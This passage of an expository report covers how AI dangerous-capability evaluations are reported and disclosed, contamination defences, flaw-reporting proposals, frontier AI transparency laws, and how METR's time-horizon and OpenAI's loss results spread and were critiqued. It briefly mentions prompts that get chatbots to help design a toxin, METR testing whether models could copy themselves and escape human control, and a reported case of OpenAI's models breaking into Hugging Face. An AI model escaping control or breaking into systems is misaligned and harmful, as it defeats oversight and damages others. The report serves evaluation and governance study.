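The Canadian principles list the subjects evaluators should cover but don't specify how much detail is enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat the test addresses, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance and how it compares with people's, and the conclusions.

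A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum and nothing otherwise. For example, if another AI model graded the answers, the minimum is to name that model. For full credit, the report must also state whether anyone modified the model for grading. A separate criterion covers whether human experts checked the model's grades.

Under the standard, a report should also state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose them in advance. In one example answer, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the AI lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and the multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the AI has the skill.

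McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for describing a poor test or a dangerous model, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the problem.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete findings that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

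The best-reported test in the o3 document met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the results are better evidence of common gaps than of bad faith. All three reviewers had helped write the standard, and they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

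A missing detail can change how readers interpret a result. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. When SecureBio asked the models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers had no warning that the easier version might hide an improvement.

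Google's report had a different gap, since it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had.

### What each tier of readers would see

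STREAM covers the public report, but evaluators must also decide what to tell experts and developers in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers: public, trusted networks and private. Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The private tier is for people who can reduce the danger, such as the model's developer. The tiers would apply to the Virology Capabilities Test roughly as follows.

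| Tier | What the evaluator would disclose |
|---|---|
| Public | The purpose of the test, the models and their scores (44% and 35%), the answer format, the experts' qualifications and scores, one example question with the virus's name removed, and the limits of a written test |
| Trusted networks | Who might misuse this skill and at which stage of an attack, a detailed analysis of the model's answers, and the prompts, tools or extra training that raised its score |
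| Private | A working method for getting dangerous answers from a particular model, biology training data that improved its score, and any unpublished questions |

The result can change which tier an item belongs in. For example, evaluators would normally name the model, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to one that gives out harmful information and has weak safeguards. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer says its model lacks an ability, because outsiders then need to check that the test was hard enough. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the public might learn only the overall level of risk.

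This is sensible protection against misuse, but the public sees the least evidence about the most dangerous models. It also gives a developer an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about it in the report.

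The two schemes conflict mainly over elicitation. Under STREAM, a public report describes it in enough detail for readers to judge the score. The Frontier Model Forum leaves most of that detail to trusted networks because it could show attackers how to get more out of a model, but acknowledges that many experts disagree. As a compromise, it would publish the number of hours spent on elicitation and the general type of tool. Readers could use this information to spot careless elicitation without learning enough to reproduce effective methods.

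Commercial secrecy makes it harder to tell why a company left something out, as it did with Anthropic's redactions. Biology training data, for instance, can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, so a company can cite public safety for an omission that mainly protects its business.

### Keeping test questions out of training data

Evaluators also withhold harmless questions, because a published test can contaminate the training data of later models. One defence is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the test's author puts in every file. It appears nowhere else on the web, so developers can search their training data for it and remove any page that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, at least one of those pages probably got into its training data.

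The method works only if developers filter out text containing the string. It also fails when someone copies or translates a question without including the string, or discusses the solution on a forum. Testing whether a model can reproduce the string does not prove whether it has learned the answers, because it may have learned one without the other.

A held-out set offers stronger protection. The evaluator publishes some questions, keeps the rest secret, and compares a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose a model gets 90% of 300 public questions right but only 70% of 100 secret ones. If the two parts are equally hard, the 20-point gap suggests contamination, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With only 25 secret questions, the margin would be about 18 points, and the evaluator could hardly tell contamination from chance.

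ISED argues that a large share of the questions should stay secret, because developers can use published ones to generate similar problems for training, but it adds that evaluators are still debating how large that share should be. Testing also makes the questions less secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer the questions each time. The developer can promise not to keep them, or the evaluator can replace them regularly, which is expensive for questions that take experts hours to write.

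Secret questions also make a result harder to check, because other researchers cannot repeat the test or look for errors in the answers. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, including government institutes, should hold the secret sets. Publishing one example question does little harm compared with releasing the whole set. Reed and colleagues criticise Anthropic's Opus 4 report for describing a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple recall or complex planning.

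### When an outsider finds a dangerous ability

People with no connection to a developer also find problems, such as a prompt that gets a public chatbot to help design a toxin. They usually find these problems after release, and they have no access to the private channel that the largest developers use to warn one another.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a proposal by 34 authors for handling flaws found in AI systems. The proposal borrows from software security, where researchers usually tell a company about a flaw and give it time to make repairs before they publish. In AI, many researchers do not know what to report or to whom. Some report nothing, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

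Under the proposal, the researcher fills in a standard form with the system tested, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. For harmful answers, the researcher should also report how often they appear, because a prompt that works in 60 of 100 attempts is a more urgent problem than one that worked once.

A new coordination centre would pass a report of a weakness to every developer, hosting company and government agency that needs it. It would also set a waiting period, consider requests to extend it and eventually publish the information. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests sharing details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

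Without a fixed date, a developer could delay publication forever by never finishing the repair. But several new models with the same weakness could appear during a twelve-month wait. Waiting also achieves less if anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. In that case, the researcher may do more good by warning others who can block the harm, such as companies that make DNA to order.

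Researchers also face legal risks, because a developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which are both common in testing. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tests several companies' models may need one from each. Longpre and Appel also propose rewards for reporting flaws and a way to report anonymously. Many companies offer little more than an email address for reports, and those that do pay rewards often restrict them to conventional security flaws.

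### What the law requires by December 2026

The principles and tiers are voluntary, but some developers now have legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as the report.

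Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

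The law does not require developers to report the number of questions, the prompts or a comparison with people, so a report could comply and still meet very few of the STREAM criteria. Developers also have to publish only when they make a model available to others, not counting access for outside testing. For models they use only internally, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

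New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the same deadline for publication as California's law but a shorter one for reporting serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency for advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

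In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the EU's AI Act, which is a strong reason to sign. Signatories with the most advanced models give a regulator, the EU's AI Office, a report on risks and safeguards before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the Code recommends, but does not require, publishing a model's technical documentation.

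| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act |
| When the main report is due | At or before release | At or before release | Before the model goes on the market |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

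California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the AI Act's rules were due to become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and a year later for older ones.

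### Late and missing system cards

Before these laws took effect, criticism was the main penalty for publishing late. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a system card and published a short one several weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier of AI capability.

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, and researchers at other companies criticized it on X. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called the handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless and said that other major developers at least documented some testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the results were still not public.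 Both critics worked for xAI's competitors, although anyone could confirm that xAI had not published the results.

xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have hastened it, but the timing alone does not show that. Nor did the dispute give rise to SB 53, which a legislator had introduced in January. California's legislators did identify the same problem, however, and wrote in the law that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient".

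The law made the timing of reports a matter of compliance, but companies still have some room to decide when a report is due. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when changes to a model are large enough to require a new report. A company in OpenAI's position in April 2025 could still argue that its model falls outside the rules, but it would now have to base that argument on a legal definition.

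By September 2026 the dispute was about what published documents left out, rather than about documents missing altogether. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May OpenAI had published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control, but its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers.

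OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattack ability. According to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control. The omission stood out because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

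The case tests the law's central idea, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as letting companies design their own safety practices while government checks what they say. If a company promises a specific rating for every model, outsiders can check whether it kept its word, whereas a vague promise is much harder to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Many commitments depended on phrases such as "as appropriate", and the paper noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

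If California penalises OpenAI for missing ratings but never challenges vague frameworks, other companies will have a reason to promise less. The state could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum level of detail for every framework. New York's law goes slightly further than California's by requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

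## How a published result spreads on X, LessWrong and newsletters

Once a result is public, people who had no part in the test copy it, shorten it and build arguments on it. The spread of METR's August 2025 measurement of GPT-5 is unusually easy to trace because much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, where old comments stay online. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Within two weeks, people had used the figures to attack the *AI 2027* scenario, and one researcher had used them in a detailed forecast revision.

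### From METR's report to a quick take

METR tested GPT-5 mainly to find out whether slightly better models might become dangerous, either by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping human control. In a later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR restated its conclusion that this was very unlikely without a dramatic break in the trend or a major change in how models work or what they can use. The time horizon was evidence for that conclusion.

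On LessWrong, a short post in *tdko's Shortform* shared the evidence from METR's report without its conclusion. The post linked to the report, gave GPT-5's time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and compared them with those of earlier models. At 50%, o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4, the previous leader, 1 hour 50 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the lead with 20 minutes. For several other results in the same thread, tdko linked to METR's posts on X, so forum users were probably getting many new figures from X.

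The post left out the confidence intervals. A commenter later gave them as 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% figure and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% figure. GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 was only 27 minutes. The ranking may be more secure than the wide intervals suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks and an easy set would have helped both. "Previous leader" means the leader among models METR had tested, and METR warns that it measures some models late and skips others.

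### An argument about *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* had published a graph with a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The curve reached a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdko's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve, and could not see how a model with eight times that horizon would appear that year.

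The increase from 25 minutes to four hours is in fact closer to tenfold:

log₂(240 / 25) ≈ 3.3 doublings

Later that month, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, only 146 days before the end of the year. At Greenblatt's estimated pace, 3.3 doublings from that date would take about 440 days, so a model would reach four hours in October 2026. The table shows that the inference holds despite the wide confidence interval.

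| GPT-5's 80% horizon | Doublings needed to reach four hours | Time needed at 135 days each | Doubling time needed to get there by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes (low end) | 4.9 | 660 days | 30 days |
| 25 minutes (estimate) | 3.3 | 440 days | 45 days |
| 65 minutes (high end) | 1.9 | 250 days | 77 days |

One of the scenario's authors replied that progress did seem slower than in *AI 2027*. The author explained that the curve was a simplified version of the forecasting model behind the scenario, apologised for this, and accepted that judging the team by it was reasonable. But GPT-5 was not strong evidence against the full model's central path to very capable AI in 2027.

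That defence is fair but hard to test. The author selected runs of the forecasting model that reached superhuman coding ability in 2027 and compared GPT-5 with those, but a flexible model can produce many such runs. METR observed in its January 2026 note on the measure's limits that the forecast depends heavily on exactly how superexponential future growth will be, and that there is little data on this.

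The commenter was right about the end of the year. On METR's original task suite, the longest 80% horizon by then was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR later measured GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, at 55 minutes on its enlarged suite. If the horizon had doubled every 135 days from GPT-5's 25 minutes, it would have reached about 53 minutes by the end of the year.

The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, however, was 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure that AXRP asked David Rein to explain. Someone who remembered only that *AI 2027* had predicted "four hours by the end of 2025" could have concluded from this figure that the prediction had come true.

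### Greenblatt's revised forecast

On 20 August Greenblatt published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*. At the start of the year he had thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps enough to bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. Instead, progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate. The doubling time was 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. He noted that a single jump at the release of o3 could explain the difference.

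He expected doublings to take about 170 days over the next two years. He also thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Going from 25 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each.

This calculation was one reason he became less confident that full automation of AI research was close. He lowered his probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, he explained that GPT-5's release had prompted him to write up his views on the year but was not the source of most of the update. The post's title could have led readers to think it was.

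Several readers were uneasy about how much people relied on one measure. One wrote that the post had made clear "just how much we're all focusing on METR's horizon lengths work", and called for other measures that forecasters could extrapolate. Another asked why people treated METR's tasks and SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, as the best indicators of progress when both covered a small part of software engineering.

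AI progress over the next year was faster than Greenblatt expected. A doubling time of 170 days would have brought the 50% horizon to about 15 hours by 20 November 2026, but METR's new estimates then put the best models at roughly a working week. Others, including Ajeya Cotra, also underestimated progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

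The *AI 2027* forecasters also changed their minds. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The August 2025 comment had correctly rejected one curve's prediction for one date, but it proved a poor guide to whether the scenario as a whole was too fast.

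### How the November 2026 update spread

METR published its new measurements on 20 November, with a warning in the title that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Kinniment and colleagues included a section on robustness checks and an appendix with detailed diagnostics of the time horizon, but most people saw the findings in a shorter form.

MIT Technology Review covered the update the same day, and Newsroom America summarised its article. The summary kept the main limitation, that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The models failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily where software can check the answer, so it is uncertain how far the gains in coding carry over to work such as choosing a research direction. The MIT Technology Review article also quoted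 Sayash Kapoor, an outside computer scientist, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

Two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave further details from The Information. It reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The headline and opening paragraphs mentioned the models' weakness in judgement but not their success rate, so a reader might assume that the models usually finish such tasks. The headline also omitted METR's warning about measurement.

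Both news accounts also said that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original graph. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four months was the faster pace among recent models. A reader who compares the new figure of 3.6 months with four months will think the pace has barely changed, although it is almost twice the headline pace.

### What gets lost

When people share a time horizon, they often leave out the success rate, the confidence interval, the kind of task and the people whose working times set the scale.

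Even the publisher's own summary can omit the success rate. METR introduced its measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, considers this phrase misleading because the models complete such tasks only some of the time. The newsletter Natural20 went further, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that took experts more than five hours, although the model's horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes.

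Newsletters also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Natural20 reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching "up to 98 hours", or more than two working weeks. It presented the upper bound as a cause for alarm and did not give the lower bound. METR soon corrected a modelling problem and lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Cotra gave the corrected figure with both ends of its interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, and told her readers not to take the number literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The upper bound of the corrected interval is more than 12 times the lower bound, a difference of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

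The kind of task matters because METR's suite is mainly software work with a clear specification. METR noted in January 2026 that all its tasks were self-contained and none involved repeated exchanges with a person, while most work that takes months requires collaboration. It therefore saw no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project.

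The hours assigned to a task depend on who is timed doing it. In a small test on problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors METR used to time its tasks. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a contractor five hours but a more knowledgeable engineer one hour. An employer deciding whether AI could replace the engineer needs the one-hour figure.

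All four details fit in one sentence: "On METR's suite of mainly software tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that took skilled people new to the project 2 hours 17 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1 to 4.5 hours)." Witkin says the graph usually spreads on X as a screenshot. Readers then have to get these details from the axis labels.

### The main criticism of the graph

In *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer published in edited form, Witkin argues that the problems lie in METR's own work, not only in careless retelling. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, such as changing conditions or mistakes with serious consequences. None of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

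Most of the criticism concerns METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, about three per task, and recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for the fastest completion, but Witkin argues that an average participant still earned more by working slowly. METR also reviewed 50 recordings and found that on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

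Defenders often reply that if all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons change but their growth rate does not. Witkin answers that the error probably varies. Experts might be only slightly faster at a short task but much faster at a long one. If so, the true horizons have grown more slowly than the graph suggests. Witkin also points out that METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact.

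Commenters accepted much of this but not Witkin's conclusion that nobody can save the graph. One thought it more useful to ask how much the graph should change one's mind, and asked Witkin for specific, testable predictions. The commenter also cited METR's follow-up work as evidence that the exponential trend extends beyond software, but that evidence is mixed. In the follow-up, the time humans needed for tasks involving video was a poor predictor of whether AI could complete them, and a 2026 study of a wide range of office and other work found a similarly weak relationship.

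### What the re-analyses found

In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians, tested whether the graph's scale is even. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian and Nguyen replaced the straight line with a curve, f, that the data could bend:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the AI system's ability, and b is the same for every system. In data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

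The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures tried. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed. But GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success falls inside the flat range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot, so it is a risky starting point for measuring growth.

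Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's repeated attempts provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. In 83% of cases, a system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one. The straight-line model would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

They did not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's ability, a, on a suitable scale instead of its horizon, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR therefore seems to have tracked ability on these tasks well, even where the horizons in minutes are misleading. They saw no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they studied. METR's November update, which has much longer tasks, extends into that range.

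A LessWrong post of 29 November dealt more directly with Witkin's complaint about the human times. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates, including the uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that no person had completed. The results were:

- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
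- Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For GPT-5, a factor of 2.3 means the horizon could be anywhere from one hour to 5 hours 15 minutes. The check therefore supports Witkin's doubts about the hours on the graph, but random errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the growth it shows. Errors that change with task length are still possible. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than METR reported, the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

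AI is making published figures easier to check, and it wrote nearly all of ErnestScribbler's code. But a good check may not spread as far as the figures it examines. ErnestScribbler's post received three points from other users and no comments in its first days.

### When OpenAI published its loss record

Developers can also give outsiders data to analyse. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity:

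loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next)

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged the industry's need for shared safety measures more urgent. He wanted developers to use loss to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

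Readers drew different lessons from the same data. On the day of the release, Raschka (2026) wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data contradicted the idea that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The two readings are compatible because loss fell much faster at the end of the record than before.

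Two days after the release, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% per year before the break and 14% per year after it.

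In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) objected that METR had left out an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined the research from that period. On this view, it was catching up and using computing power it had not used before. gw did not claim to be certain of this, but considered it the explanation that others had to beat, and called METR's main plot "clickbaity" because many people would not read further.

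The objection affects how to read the factor of seven, which compares a fast period with an unusually slow one. METR's two rates imply an average fall of very roughly 0.045 a year over the whole record. The recent pace is three to four times that average, which is still a large acceleration but well short of sevenfold. The fast period also covers less than ten months, too short to show whether the pace will last.

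Other doubts concerned the measurement. Mowshowitz collected reactions from X, including the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the graph might be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into pieces, and it was unclear whether the figures corrected for this. Mowshowitz thought an artefact possible but unlikely. OpenAI also acknowledged that the sample of code was small.

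Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. A limit based only on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into that stage.

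The release also prompted a rival, Anthropic, to publish a sensitive measure of its own progress. Mowshowitz and others publicly urged the company to release equivalent figures, and its chief science officer did so on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described the company as "responding in kind" and set out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A month earlier, Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. Outsiders do not know whether that evidence included the loss figures, though one commentator on X strongly suspected that it did.

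On 5 December, METR followed up with a possible explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own MCI, did not: models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR called this a hypothesis and warned that the research note had received less review than its usual reports. The next morning, the Swedish news site Techkoll published an AI-written, human-reviewed summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which included both warnings in its opening lines.

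### Influence on the field's attention

People in the field believe METR's graph has changed what others think about. Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang said in 2025 that it introduced many people to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

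This testimony is weak evidence about cause. People share a striking graph partly because they already care about its subject, and models were improving visibly while the graph spread. Testing this properly would require comparing results of similar quality and importance that received very different amounts of attention, then tracking what researchers worked on afterwards. It would also require separating the effect of a post on X from that of the newspaper article or conversation that followed it.

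By its authors' account, *AI 2027* was mostly written, and their views were already formed, before METR published its graph. Because they have since praised METR's measure, an observer could easily make the mistake of assuming that the graph inspired the scenario.

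## Leaks, early announcements and results that needed correcting

Between late 2024 and 2026, a draft announcement leaked, a benchmark's funder went undisclosed, and Meta promoted a leaderboard score for a model it had not released. OpenAI announced a mathematics result before its rivals and later had to withdraw a claim of mathematical discovery. Outsiders or contractors noticed most of the problems, and corrections took anywhere from hours to months.

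### The Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable online store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the store was connected to the company's blog and held nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The publishing software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately.

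In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos its most powerful model by far and wrote that it scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected such models to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give organisations early access to strengthen their code. The passages that Fortune quoted contain no scores and do not explain how Anthropic tested the model.

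Anthropic closed the store on the day Fortune told it about the leak, but the files may have been open for much longer. The company blamed "human error", described the files as early drafts, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. This confirmation made claims that nobody outside the company could check seem more credible, and Anthropic did not publish benchmark summaries until April.

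Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. By 15:15 GMT CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). The timing makes the leak a likely cause, though probably not the only one. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*, an automated news summary, puts that day's fall in the S&P 500 at about 1%, which would account for only a small part of these losses. Investors were already nervous. Quinn's *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* reported that some of the same shares had fallen on 23 February after Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities.

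Analysts doubted that investors had drawn the right conclusion. Berenberg, a bank quoted by Sharecast News, estimated that Claude's existing security tools competed in only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. It considered the news bad for vulnerability-management companies such as Tenable, but called the wider sell-off harsh. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Stephens, another financial firm, suggested models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. This argument was about demand for security products, so exact scores would not have settled it.

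A rule keeping drafts about unreleased models out of the publishing system until release day would have prevented the leak. Making every new file private by default would also have worked, without relying on each employee to remember to change the setting.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

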